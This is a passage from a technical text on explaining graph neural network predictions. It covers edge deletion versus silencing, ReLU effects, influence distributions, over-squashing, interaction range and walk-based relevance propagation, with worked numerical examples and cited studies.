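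The same deletion in a one-layer GCN, with its weight set to 1, raises A's output from 1 to about 1.32. When an edge is removed, the network loses a message and the neighbouring edges get larger factors. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (2022) separates these two effects. In a GAT, the attention weights must add up to 1, so removing one neighbour raises the weights on the others.

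An alternative is to silence the edge by setting its message to zero while leaving the graph and all the factors unchanged. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) proves that silencing and deleting give the same output if every layer meets two conditions. Adding a zero message must not change the aggregation's result, and the factor on each message must not depend on which other edges exist. A GIN that sums its messages meets both conditions. Averaging fails the first, and GCN and GAT fail the second.

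They then compared deletion and silencing in untrained networks on a small graph, trying every possible set of edges. The largest difference in the output score was 0 for a GIN, 0.605 for a GCN and 0.715 for GATv2, a later version of GAT. For GraphSAGE, another common architecture, it was 0 when the network summed messages and 0.410 when it averaged them. The two GraphSAGE networks had the same weights, so the aggregation alone caused their results to differ.

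The choice between deleting and silencing edges also matters for trained networks. Di Mauro and colleagues trained models with two to five layers on nine graph-classification datasets. For each model, they used Integrated Gradients to rank the edges twice, once based on deletion and once on silencing, and tested both rankings with both kinds of removal. In nine of the 11 usable combinations of a dataset with GCN or GATv2, each ranking had a larger effect than the other when tested with the kind of removal it was based on. A test that removes edges can therefore favour a ranking method simply because the test and the method remove edges in the same way. For GIN, however, the two kinds of removal agreed to within 0.00001 on all nine datasets.

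The right kind of removal depends on the question. If a chemist asks what the model would predict for a molecule without a certain bond, we have to delete the bond, although the result may be a molecule that can't exist. If the chemist asks how much the message across that bond contributed to the actual prediction, silencing the message comes closer to measuring that, but it can produce combinations of messages and factors that never occurred in training.

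### What ReLU hides

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so removing a message can change the output a great deal even when the message's gradient is zero. Suppose a node receives messages of 2 and −3 and applies ReLU to their sum. The output is ReLU(−1) = 0, and both gradients are zero because a small change to either message leaves the sum negative. But removing the −3 raises the output to 2.

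Deleting the message of −3 raises the output, but deleting the message of 2 leaves it at 0, so deletion gives the 2 a score of 0. The Shapley values are 1 for the message of 2 and −1 for the message of −3. Integrated Gradients gives both messages a score of 0 if we scale them up together from zero, because their sum is never positive along the way.

With ReLU, the output is polynomial in the edge weights only while the same neurons stay active. If we give the −3 message a weight $w$, the output is $2-3w$ when $w$ is below 2/3 and 0 when $w$ is above it. Deleting an edge can switch many neurons on or off at once, which can then switch others in later layers.

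He and Mishne extend their result to ReLU networks by assuming that every neuron is active independently and with the same probability. On average, the network then behaves like a linear one. This is a strong assumption for a GNN because neighbouring nodes receive many of the same messages. We also can't tell from an average over possible activations which neurons were active in the prediction we want to trace.

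*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the switching by replacing ReLU with $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is learned, and the usual normalisation with a learned scaling. The output is then a single polynomial in the node features, so Integrated Gradients can be computed exactly, apart from rounding. A network with three such blocks needs only four gradient evaluations. The squares still multiply features together, so the method must still choose how to divide their joint effect.

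### Node and feature scores also depend on the graph

A node supplies its own features and also passes on messages from other nodes. In the example, setting B's feature to 0 lowers the output by 4, but removing B and its edges lowers it by 10, because this also blocks D's message. *Higher-Order Explanations* objects that scoring a node by its input features may capture only the node's role in the first layer.

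When all features are the same, the scores measure only the graph's structure. If we set every feature to 1, A's output is 8, the number of walks that end there. Gradient times input gives A 3, B 2, C 2 and D 1, which are the numbers of walks from each node to A. Deleting the edge A–B lowers A's score from 3 to 2, although A's feature hasn't changed. Four of the nine datasets that Di Mauro and colleagues used have constant node features, so a high "feature" score in those datasets can only reflect a node's position in the graph.

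A zero feature is also different from an absent one. In Cora, a zero means that a word doesn't occur in a paper, and a model can use that information, but gradient times input always gives a zero feature a score of 0. In the example, C's feature is 0, so C scores 0. But removing C and its edge lowers the output by 1, because A's own number can no longer travel to C and back.

To remove a node's features without removing the node, we have to put something in their place. Muschalik and colleagues use the average over the graph, and they leave the edges alone because GNNs often do badly on isolated pieces of a graph. The average in the example is 2. Comparing each feature with 2 instead of 0 changes the scores completely:

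| Node | Feature | Score against 0 | Score against 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | | 12 | −4 |

Both columns satisfy conservation. If every feature were 2, the output would be 16, which is 4 more than the actual output. B's score falls to 0 because its feature is exactly average, while C's feature value of 0 now counts as unusually low.

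Real nodes have many features, and the weight matrix in each layer mixes them. Suppose a node has features $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, we ignore its neighbours, and both layers turn the pair $(x, y)$ into $(x+y, x-y)$. After layer 1, the node holds 5 and −1, which each depend on both features. Layer 2 gives 4 and 6, which are $2x$ and $2y$, so the first output depends only on $x$. A ReLU between the layers would change the −1 to 0, and both outputs would become 5, which is $x+y$. The first output would then depend on $y$ as well, although the weights are the same. Adding a node's feature scores into one node score loses more information, since scores of 3 and −3 add up to 0, the same total as for two features the model doesn't use.

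Dividing credit between features and structure raises a similar difficulty. B's message to A is the edge weight times B's feature, or $1 \times 2$. If either were zero, the message would be zero, so measured against zero, the whole 2 is a joint effect. We could instead measure against averages. The average feature is 2, and the average edge weight is 1/2 because three of the six pairs of nodes have an edge. The message then divides into a constant of 1 and an edge effect of 1, with no feature effect or joint effect.

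Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, prove that the division of a prediction into feature, structure and joint parts is unique once we choose a reference distribution, meaning the typical features and structure to compare with. Their model keeps these parts separate and uses averages over the training graphs as the reference, giving each graph equal weight. On most of the real datasets they tested, ordinary GNNs predicted better than this model.

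A model that avoids the multiplication can lose track of which edge leads to which neighbour. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an early model for molecules, published by Duvenaud and colleagues in 2015, adds up the neighbours' data and the edges' data separately. Suppose an atom has neighbours with features 1 and 2 and bonds with features 1 and 2. Both sums are 3, whichever bond leads to which neighbour. We could give "oxygen" and "double bond" scores from these sums, but not "double bond to oxygen". Gilmer and colleagues' own model can represent that combination, because each of its messages depends on the bond and the neighbour together.

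### One edge, two messages

An undirected edge carries a message in each direction, and a single score for the edge hides how different their effects can be. Silencing B → A in both layers lowers A's output by 10, while silencing A → B lowers it by only 1. Silencing both directions lowers it by 10, not the sum of 11, because the walk ABA uses both directions and is counted in both scores.

Scoring each direction of an edge separately can also be misleading, since a chemical bond, for example, can't be removed in only one direction. Di Mauro and colleagues repeated their experiment with the two directions of each edge grouped together. Each ranking then did better under its own kind of removal in all 11 combinations, up from nine.

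Some relations have a direction, such as a payment from one account to another. The standard GCN assumes an undirected graph, so people often add a reverse edge for every directed one. Suppose the data in the example contain an edge from B to D but none from D to B. Adding the reverse edge lets D's 5 reach A, so 5 of the 12 in the output depends on a message along an edge that wasn't in the original data.

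Sun, Li and Dong (2025), in *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*, compared explanations of GCN-based models trained on graphs with reverse edges added and on graphs that kept their original directions, using a different normalisation for the latter. They produced the explanations with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which learn which edges matter to a prediction. For the test they built DiLink, a synthetic dataset in which one-way or two-way edges connect two random graphs. The correct explanation is known in advance, so they could measure the AUC, which is the probability that an edge in the correct explanation ranks above one outside it and is 0.5 for a random ranking.

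| Dataset | Method | Reverse edges added | Direction kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiLink-Motif | GNNExplainer | 0.793 | 0.914 |
| DiLink-Motif | PGExplainer | 0.778 | 0.905 |
| DiLink-Base | GNNExplainer | 0.777 | 0.905 |
| DiLink-Base | PGExplainer | 0.769 | 0.895 |

On four standard synthetic datasets where direction doesn't matter, the AUC changed by at most 0.025. The improvement on DiLink is large and consistent across both methods. But Sun and colleagues trained a new model for each version of the graph, so the improvement doesn't show that the methods became better at explaining a given model. A model that can't distinguish the two directions may rely on different edges from those in the intended answer, and a faithful explanation of that model would then score badly.

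Their results on citation and shopping networks are less consistent. Keeping the direction raised Fidelity+ in seven of ten comparisons, for example from 0.673 to 0.824 for GNNExplainer on Cora. It lowered Fidelity- in seven of ten. These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper's formulas for the two measures are nearly the reverse of the usual ones. Under the paper's formulas, a low Fidelity- means that removing the explanation hardly changes the prediction, which would normally count against the explanation.

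## How much does an input at a given distance influence the output?

Being inside the receptive field doesn't tell us how much an input matters, and the effect usually shrinks with distance. We can measure it with $I(v,u)$, the influence score of node $u$ on node $v$ from the work of Xu and colleagues on jumping knowledge networks, which adds up the absolute values in the Jacobian. Dividing each score by the total for $v$ gives the influence distribution:

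$$I_v(u) = \frac{I(v,u)}{\sum_z I(v,z)}.$$

The earlier four-node example has edges A–B, A–C and B–D. In the two-layer network that adds up messages, the derivatives of A's output with respect to the inputs of A, B, C and D are 3, 2, 2 and 1, the same as the walk counts. A's own input therefore has 37.5% of the influence, B's and C's have 25% each, and D's has 12.5%.

### Influence as a random walk

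If a GCN averages its messages, we can estimate the influence distribution without knowing the weights. Xu and colleagues proved that, under an assumption about ReLU, the expected influence distribution of a $T$-layer network gives each node the probability that a $T$-step random walk from the target node ends there. At each step, the walk either moves to a neighbour or stays put, with the same probability for every option.

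In the example, a walker at A goes to A, B or C with probability 1/3 each. From B it goes to A, B or D with probability 1/3 each, and from C it goes to A or C with probability 1/2 each. The probability that it is at A after two steps is 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 7/18. For B it is 4/18, for C 5/18 and for D 2/18. C has more influence than B because C has fewer neighbours, so its own input makes up half of its average in layer 1, while B's makes up a third.

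The proof uses the chain rule to write the derivative as a sum over all paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its averaging factors, its weights, and a term that is 1 if every ReLU along the path is active and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues assume that every path is active with the same probability. All nodes share the same weights, so in expectation the weights and this probability multiply every node's derivative by the same amount, and they cancel when each derivative is divided by the total. This leaves only the averaging factors, whose product along a path is the probability that the walker takes it.

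The standard GCN factor gives nearly the same result. In the example, it changes A's share from 39% to 36%, B's from 22% to 20%, C's from 28% to 31%, and D's from 11% to 13%.

The theorem also shows that in a deep network, the influence distribution hardly depends on which node we are predicting, because the position of a random walk after many steps hardly depends on where it started. In the example, the distribution approaches 30% for A, 30% for B, 20% for C and 20% for D. In an expander, a well-connected graph with no bottlenecks, the number of steps this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. A gradient-based trace of a deep GCN on such a graph would mostly show which nodes have many neighbours.

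ReLU can change the influence distribution for a particular set of inputs. Suppose that layer 1 computes ReLU(2 − average) instead of the plain average. The average at B is 8/3, so B holds 0 after layer 1, and no path through B carries any influence. The influence distribution for A becomes 5/12, 2/12, 5/12 and 0. D's share falls from 11% to 0, although the graph and the inputs are the same. The theorem allows for this because, like He and Mishne's result for ReLU networks, it only describes an average over patterns of activation. The assumption about ReLU can also fail systematically, for example if training produces neurons that are nearly always off at a certain kind of node.

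Xu and colleagues compared maps of influence in trained GCNs with maps of the corresponding random walks, and the two look much alike. For networks with residual connections, which carry a node's old embedding forward, the influence maps resembled those of lazy walks, in which the walker stays put more often. These comparisons are by eye, on example nodes. I would trust the theorem as a default expectation for how influence spreads in a GCN, but I wouldn't use it in place of the actual derivative.

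### Over-squashing

The influence distribution gives each input's share of the influence, so it doesn't show whether the total is large or tiny. Alon and Yahav introduced the term over-squashing in 2021 to describe how a network squeezes an exponentially growing number of messages into vectors of fixed size. Later work used the Jacobian to define it as a loss of sensitivity to distant inputs.

Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, proved a limit on this sensitivity. They consider layers of the form

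$$h_v^{(t+1)} = \sigma\Big(c_r W_r^{(t)} h_v^{(t)} + c_a W_a^{(t)} \sum_u \hat{A}_{vu}\, h_u^{(t)}\Big),$$

where $\hat{A}_{vu}$ is the factor on the message from $u$ to $v$, and the constants $c_r$ and $c_a$ set the balance between a node's own embedding and its messages. GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE all fit this form. After $T$ layers,

$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_v^{(T)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}} \right\| \le (c_\sigma\, w\, p)^T\, (S^T)_{vu}, \qquad S = c_r I + c_a \hat{A}.$$

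The Lipschitz constant $c_\sigma$ is the largest factor by which the function $\sigma$ can stretch the difference between two inputs, and it is 1 for ReLU. The largest absolute value of any weight matrix entry is $w$, and the width $p$ is how many numbers each embedding contains. Every new number combines $p$ old ones, each multiplied by at most $w$, so one layer can enlarge a signal by a factor of at most $c_\sigma w p$.

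The last term is the only one that depends on which two nodes we pick. The matrix $S$ holds the factors that one layer applies, and its $T$-th power sums the $T$-step walks from $u$ to $v$, each weighted by the product of its factors. In the averaging example, with the self-loops included in $\hat{A}$ and $c_r$ set to 0, this term is 1/9 for D and A. The other terms are 1, so the bound is 1/9, which equals the derivative.

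The bound is rarely that tight. If the embeddings had 64 numbers and the weights all had magnitude 0.1, $c_\sigma w p$ would be 6.4 and the bound would rise to about 4.6. But if their signs were random, most of the terms would cancel, and a layer (ignoring ReLU) would multiply a typical signal by only about 0.8. The bound is therefore informative only when it is small, in which case the output barely depends on the input.

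How quickly the last term shrinks depends on the graph. Di Giovanni and colleagues worked it out for three graphs, for a GCN with exactly as many layers as the distance $r$ between two chosen nodes:

| Graph | Formula | At distance 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring with extra crossing edges | $(3/2)^{-(r-1)}$ | 0.026 |
| Plain ring | $2^{-(r-1)}$ | 0.0020 |
| Clique joined to a path | $2^{-(r-2)}/(r\sqrt{r-2})$ | 0.00014 |

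They then trained GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE and GAT to copy a label from one of the two nodes to the other. All four did worst on the clique and path (in a clique, every node is a neighbour of every other), better on the plain ring and best on the ring with crossing edges, as the formulas predict. At the same distance and depth, a model could copy the label perfectly on one graph and do no better than guessing on another, so depth alone can't explain the failures. Wider GCNs could copy the label over longer distances. However, extra width raises the sensitivity to every input, and the output remains more sensitive to nearby inputs than to distant ones.

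Adding layers beyond the distance $r$ is the obvious remedy, since it opens up more walks. Di Giovanni and colleagues show that it helps less than one might hope. When the number of layers is only a little above $r$, they bound the Jacobian by a constant times

$$\gamma \left(\frac{2 c_\sigma w p}{d_{\min}}\right)^{r},$$

where $\gamma$ is the number of walks between the two nodes that fit into the network's layers and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest number of neighbours that any node has. If the fraction is below 1 and there are few walks, the bound still falls exponentially with distance. With far more layers, the gradients that drive training can shrink towards zero, so the network may never learn to use the longer walks.

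Influence also depends on more than distance. Di Giovanni and colleagues make the same assumption about ReLU as Xu and colleagues, and add up over all layers the difference between a node's sensitivity to itself and its sensitivity to another node. The total is roughly proportional to the commute time, the average number of steps a random walker takes to get from one node to the other and back. Dividing the commute time by twice the number of edges gives the effective resistance, the electrical resistance between the nodes if every edge were a one-ohm resistor. Two nodes ten steps apart on a path have an effective resistance of 10, but two nodes ten steps apart on a ring of 20 nodes have an effective resistance of 5, because two routes connect them.

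This applies to networks that weight every edge equally, apart from adjusting for the number of neighbours. Attention could help or hurt, depending on whether it gives less weight to irrelevant messages or to useful ones. In the copying task, GAT was only slightly more robust than the other networks.

### How far does a trained model's influence extend?

Bounds describe what a network can't do. To find out what a trained network does, we can compute its derivatives and sort them by distance. Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, summarise them by the average distance, weighted by influence:

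$$\hat{\rho}_v = \sum_u I_v(u)\, d(v,u).$$

For A in the averaging example, this is (9 × 1 + 2 × 2)/18, or about 0.72 hops.

Bamberger and colleagues derive a version of the range measure without the normalisation from four requirements. The range at a node should depend only on what that node receives. If the output copies a single input $r$ hops away, the range should be $r$. The ranges of separate interactions should add up, and doubling an interaction should double its range. For linear functions of one feature per node, the only measure that meets all four is the sum of each interaction's absolute strength times its distance. With this measure, ten neighbours at distance 1 give a range of 10, so in practice they prefer the average.

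The range, or average distance of inputs weighted by their influence, can be low even when distant inputs affect the output. In one experiment, linear GCNs were trained on a line of nodes to predict the result of five rounds of mixing between neighbours. Inputs up to five hops away affect the result, but the true range is only 1.33 hops because most of the weight stays near the target. During training, the ranges of the deeper models approached this value.

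Bianchi keeps the whole distribution over distances, which he calls the realized interaction profile. He starts from one number that represents the prediction, such as the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and measures the size of that number's gradient with respect to each node's features. For features that can only take certain values, such as a label, he replaces the input with another allowed value and measures how much the number changes. The range $R_q$ is the smallest radius that contains at least a fraction $q$ of the total influence. In the averaging example, the profile for A is 7/18 at distance 0, 9/18 at distance 1 and 2/18 at distance 2. $R_{50}$ is therefore 1, and $R_{90}$ is 2 because distances 0 and 1 together contain 88.9% of the influence, just under 90%.

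Random walks explain why these ranges are often much shorter than the receptive field. A walker on a path keeps turning back, so after $T$ steps it is typically only about $\sqrt{T}$ hops from the start. Bianchi proves that the range of repeated averaging grows in the same way on paths, ladders and similar graphs, so doubling the range takes about four times as many layers. In one of his experiments, a recurrence that mixes in the original input at every step had an $R_{90}$ of 23 hops on a path of 120 nodes when run until it stopped changing. The same trained model had an $R_{90}$ of 7 hops when stopped after 20 steps and 18 hops when stopped after 160. The square-root rule assumes that no weight is negative. Filters that combine positive and negative weights can approximate the same result with a number of steps roughly proportional to the range.

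Bianchi also tested whether models learn to use distant inputs when the task requires it. In Marked PathCopy, each graph is a path on which a marked source node carries one of five labels, and the model has to reproduce that label at a marked query node. Three distractor nodes carry labels of their own. He trained each model on 5,000 graphs with the source 2 to 10 hops from the query, then tested it at longer distances. On new graphs within the trained distances, all the models in the table were at least 99.6% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing.

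| Model | How information spreads | 11 hops | 15 hops | 20 hops | 21 hops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GatedGCN | 20 local layers | 54.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| A-DGN | 20 local steps with shared weights | 92.7% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 20.4% |
| Stable-ChebNet | One filter that reaches 20 hops | 100% | 99.7% | 95.4% | 20.0% |
| Tikhonov | An equation that links all nodes | 100% | 97.7% | 30.1% | 24.4% |
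| GraphGPS | Local layers and global attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Stable-ChebNet collapses at 21 hops because its receptive field extends only 20 hops. GatedGCN and A-DGN have the same reach but fail at much shorter distances. In a related experiment, Bianchi compared two ways of writing the same family of filters, both with a reach of 20 hops. At 15 hops, one version was 100% accurate and the other 19.3%. Both can in theory represent the same filters, but training could find the right coefficients more easily for the first version.

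RingTransfer, in which the source and the query sit on opposite sides of a ring, shows another way for distant influence to go wrong. A graph filter can be described by a curve showing how strongly it amplifies each eigenvalue of the matrix that mixes neighbours. A ring of 40 nodes has 21 distinct eigenvalues. Bianchi fitted a filter to them that should carry a signal exactly 20 hops, and it matched the target almost perfectly at those 21 points. Between those points, the typical error was 6.63, although the target curve stays between −1 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic the error rose to about 52,400, because huge positive and negative terms nearly cancelled and left mostly rounding error. With 10 hops and a smaller ring, the error was just under 1 in either arithmetic. For the 20-hop filter, even an exact derivative of the formula would not describe what the computer calculated.

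A model can have a longer range and still make less accurate predictions. On a task that required computing a weighted average over the whole graph, GraphGPS had 38.5% of its influence beyond 20 hops and Stable-ChebNet had none, but GraphGPS's error was more than ten times as large. The Tikhonov model solves its equation iteratively, and stopping after five steps instead of 30 raised $R_{90}$ from 18.8 to 38.8 hops but made the predictions far worse.

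### Does over-squashing matter in practice?

Part of the disagreement about oversquashing is over what the word means. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) argue in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and More* that people use it for two separate problems. One is a computational bottleneck, a large computation tree in which a great many messages end up in one vector. The other is a topological bottleneck, a narrow passage in the graph itself.

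A low derivative doesn't show that the graph has a bottleneck. The main counterexample is a square grid, which has no narrow passage but still produces low sensitivity. On a 6-by-6 grid, 252 shortest paths join opposite corners, but in a ten-layer GCN with averaging, one corner has only about 0.01% of the influence on the other by the random-walk theorem. An equal share for each of the 36 nodes would be 2.8%. A computational bottleneck can also occur in a single layer, at a hub with very many neighbours. Rewiring the graph with extra edges, the usual remedy for narrow passages, makes the computation tree larger.

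In *Position*, Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) go further and argue that over-squashing hardly matters on the datasets people use. In their view, the useful information usually lies within a few hops, and the model rarely has to process the whole receptive field jointly. They tested three rewiring methods on seven node-classification and four graph-classification datasets, with 2 to 64 layers. On Cora, a plain GCN reached 77.1% and the rewired versions reached 75.4% to 77.7%. The plain GCN did best with two layers on all seven node-classification datasets.

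Kormann and colleagues also tried GCNII, a variant designed to work at any depth, and on Cora it scored 76.3% with both 2 and 64 layers. This is better evidence that the distant papers have little to add than a two-layer optimum for GCNs, which could simply mean that deep GCNs are hard to train. The exceptions are Proteins, where two of the rewiring methods raised the best accuracy from 66.5% to about 73%, and Roman-Empire, where GCNII improved from 56.9% with two layers to 65.1% with four.

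They also looked for a link between accuracy and curvature, which is strongly negative at narrow passages. They used two definitions of curvature. Less negative curvature went with significantly higher accuracy under one definition on three of the ten datasets, and under both definitions on none. I don't think this settles much. Rewiring does more to a graph than widen its passages, and a task like Cora, where nearby papers are enough, can't show what happens when distant ones are needed.

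Measurements of range suggest that the influence of distant inputs depends on the task. Bamberger and colleagues examined datasets proposed specifically as long-range tests. On two peptide tasks, the message-passing networks had a range of about 1 hop and did better than models with global attention, whose range was longer. On VOCSuperpixels, where the task is to classify each small region of an image, the message-passing networks had a range of 2 to 3 hops, and the attention models had a range of about 10 hops and did better. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only six architectures, which differ in much more than range.

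Bianchi tested this more directly on pairs of atoms from different molecules whose surroundings were identical out to two, three or four bonds. He had trained models predict which atom had the larger charge. When he removed everything beyond the matching surroundings, the models did no better than chance. With the complete molecules, GatedGCN with 20 layers was right 62% of the time and GRIT, an attention model, 69%, so distant atoms carry information that models can use. The benefit was smaller for pairs that matched further out. GatedGCN's accuracy fell from 74% at two bonds to 54% at four. Bianchi chose pairs whose charges differed noticeably despite the matching surroundings, so the test doesn't show how often distant atoms matter in ordinary molecules.

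These findings are compatible with the theory. Di Giovanni and colleagues themselves say that over-squashing is a problem only if the task depends on nodes that communicate badly, and that low sensitivity to such nodes can even be useful if the task doesn't depend on them. The evidence doesn't include a popular benchmark where someone has shown that the answer depends on particular distant nodes and that over-squashing keeps a model from using them.

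### Reading a low score for a distant node

When a trace gives a near-zero score to a distant node that we know matters, the score is often accurate and the model is failing to use that node. In Marked PathCopy, the source label determines the correct answer, so we would expect the source to score highly. But when Bianchi changed only the label of sources 15 hops from the query, none of GatedGCN's predicted classes changed, so a trace that gave those sources a high score would have been wrong about this model. When he moved the query to 2 to 10 hops from the source in the same graph, the model copied the label correctly.

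A model can make poor use of the right input and still be influenced by other distant inputs. MP-SSM, another model with a 20-hop reach, also rarely followed the source at 15 hops, but changing the distractors' labels altered its prediction about half the time.

Kormann and colleagues object that measures based on the Jacobian don't separate the effects of the model from those of the graph. The objection is fair if the aim is to diagnose over-squashing, since a low derivative could come from a bottleneck in the graph, from small weights or from training in which the distant inputs didn't prove useful. Tracing, however, needs the combined effect, because the prediction came from this model on this graph. They also point out that averaging over all nodes at the same distance can hide a single distant node with an unusually large influence, so a range can't replace individual scores.

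A low derivative still doesn't mean a small contribution. In the averaging example, the output at A is 7/18 × 1 + 4/18 × 2 + 5/18 × 0 + 2/18 × 5 = 25/18, or about 1.39. Measured against inputs of zero, the output divides quite differently from the influence:

| Node | Feature | Share of influence | Share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 39% | 28% |
| B | 2 | 22% | 32% |
| C | 0 | 28% | 0% |
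| D | 5 | 11% | 40% |

D is the furthest node and has the least influence, but it contributes the most because its feature is large. C has more influence than B but contributes nothing.

Small scores can also add up. Suppose the target's only neighbour is a hub with 99 other neighbours. In a two-layer GCN with averaging, the target and the hub each have about 25% of the influence on the target, while each of the other 99 nodes has about 0.5%. Together those 99 nodes have 49%, but a list of the five highest-scoring nodes would omit almost all of them.

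## Can a prediction be divided among walks through the graph?

When a network only adds up messages, its output is the sum of its walk values. Nonlinear functions such as ReLU make the output harder to divide among walks. In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues propose GNN-LRP, which gives every walk a score. Under certain conditions, the scores add up exactly to the output.

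### Expanding the prediction in the edge weights

A Taylor expansion describes a function by its value and derivatives at a reference point. Schnake and colleagues expand the prediction in the edge weights instead of the node features, because the network uses the edges in every layer. Their reference point is the same graph with every edge weight, including those of the self-loops, multiplied by a small positive number $s$.

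The running example has edges A–B, A–C and B–D, features A = 1, B = 2, C = 0 and D = 5, and two layers that add up messages. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ again be the weights of A–B, B–D and A–C, and let $\ell$ be the weight of every self-loop. The output at A is

$$y = \ell^2 + 4a\ell + a^2 + 5ab + c^2,$$

which is 12 when all the weights are 1. Every term contains exactly two weights, one for each layer, so multiplying all the weights by $s$ multiplies the output by $s^2$. Expanding around the shrunken graph divides the 12 as follows:

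| $s$ | Value at the reference point | First-order terms | Second-order terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 2.16 | 9.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.0012 | 0.2376 | 11.7612 |

As $s$ approaches 0, only the second-order terms survive. In a network with $T$ layers, only the terms of order $T$ survive, which gives

$$f(\Lambda) = \sum_{\mathcal{B}} R_{\mathcal{B}}, \qquad R_{\mathcal{B}} = \frac{1}{\alpha_{\mathcal{B}}!}\, \frac{\partial^T f}{\partial \lambda_{1} \cdots \partial \lambda_{T}}\; \lambda_{1} \cdots \lambda_{T}.$$

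Here $\Lambda$ contains all the edge weights, and $\mathcal{B}$ is a bag of $T$ edges with weights $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_T$. An edge can occur in a bag more than once, and the order doesn't matter. $\alpha_{\mathcal{B}}!$ is the product of the factorials of the number of times each edge occurs in the bag. For the bag that contains A–B twice, the second derivative of $a^2$ is 2, and dividing by 2! gives a score of 1.

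The result also holds for networks with ReLU if the update functions and the readout are piecewise linear and positively homogeneous. A piecewise linear function consists of linear pieces joined together. With a positively homogeneous function, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. ReLU has both properties, and so does a layer of weights without biases.

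The proof uses the fact that shrinking all the edge weights by the same factor changes the size of each neuron's input but never its sign. The same neurons stay active from the full graph to the reference point, so along that line the network is a single polynomial whose terms each contain $T$ weights. Derivatives of order lower than $T$ still contain some weights, so they shrink to zero with $s$, and those of order higher than $T$ are zero everywhere. The reference point approaches the empty graph but never reaches it, because the linear pieces meet at zero and the derivatives may not exist there.

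Some predictions need a small change before they meet the conditions. Schnake and colleagues wanted to explain a network's prediction of a molecule's dipole moment, which is the length of a vector. Length is positively homogeneous but not piecewise linear, so they replaced it with the vector's component in the direction the network had predicted, and held that direction fixed. This makes the last step linear without changing the predicted value for the molecule.

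To get from bags to walks, we give each edge a separate weight in each layer, so that every term belongs to one walk. For example, the term $4a\ell$ splits into 2 for BAA and 2 for BBA. The eight walks get the same values as before, from 0 for CAA to 5 for DBA. These values add up to 12, while the equal shares for edges added up to 11. The difference arises because the shrunken graph has no working self-loops, so the 1 that stays at A now counts as a contribution too.

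If we add up the walks' scores by the node where each walk starts, we get 3 for A, 4 for B, 0 for C and 5 for D. These are the same node scores that gradient times input gives. The walks contain all the information in the node scores and also show that D's score of 5 depends on B.

Conservation doesn't guarantee that a score predicts the effect of a removal. Every walk through a neuron that ReLU has set to zero scores 0, even if removing one of the neuron's incoming messages would make its output positive.

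### Nested gradient times input

Computing a derivative of order $T$ directly is difficult in a large network. Schnake and colleagues prove that we can instead compute each walk's score from $T$ first-order derivatives, working backwards from the output. At each step, we differentiate with respect to one layer edge and multiply by that edge's weight.

For the walk DBA, we first differentiate the output with respect to the weight of the edge from B to A in layer 2. This gives 8, B's value after layer 1. That 8 is the sum of 1 from A, 2 from B and 5 from D along the edges into B in layer 1. Differentiating this sum with respect to the weight of D → B gives 5, the score of the walk. Schnake and colleagues call this method GNN-GI, after gradient times input, and use it as a baseline.

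Biases break conservation for GNN-GI. Suppose B adds a bias of −2 to its sum in layer 1 before applying ReLU. B then holds 6 instead of 8, and the output at A falls from 12 to 10. The derivatives haven't changed, so the walk scores still add up to 12. The expansion fails here because the bias stays at −2 when the edge weights shrink.

The other weakness is noise. A deep ReLU network has many linear pieces, and a tiny change in the input can move it to a piece with a very different gradient, even if the output barely changes. People call this gradient shattering. When Schnake and colleagues treated the image classifier VGG-16 as a GNN on a grid of pixels, the walk scores from GNN-GI were visibly noisier than those from GNN-LRP.

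### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the derivative with a rule for dividing each neuron's score among its inputs. GNN-LRP applies such a rule one walk at a time. For a GCN, the rule is

$$z_{jk} = \lambda_{JK}\, h_j \left(w_{jk} + \gamma \max(0, w_{jk})\right), \qquad R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{i} z_{ik}}\; R_{kL\ldots}.$$

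Here $j$ is a neuron in the sending node $J$ and holds one number of that node's embedding, while $k$ is a neuron in the receiving node $K$. Neuron $j$ has value $h_j$, $\lambda_{JK}$ is the factor on the message, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight connecting the two neurons. $R_{kL\ldots}$ is the score already passed back from the output to $k$ along the rest of the walk. The fraction divides $z_{jk}$, the contribution of $j$ to $k$, by the total contribution from all the neurons $i$, in any node, that send to $k$. The walk's score is the sum of the scores of all the neurons at its first node.

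The parameter $\gamma$ multiplies positive weights by $1+\gamma$ and leaves negative weights unchanged. For example, suppose each node now has two non-negative features, $x$ and $y$, and a neuron in B sums $x - y$ over the messages from A, B and D. Let A have features (1, 0), B (2, 3) and D (5, 1). Their contributions are 1, −1 and 4, so the neuron's value is 4. Suppose also that a score of 4 has come back to this neuron from A.

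With $\gamma = 0$, each sender's score is its contribution. With $\gamma = 1$, the positive parts count double, so the contributions become 2 from A, 4 − 3 = 1 from B and 10 − 1 = 9 from D. These add up to 12, and each sender's score is its share of that total, multiplied by 4.

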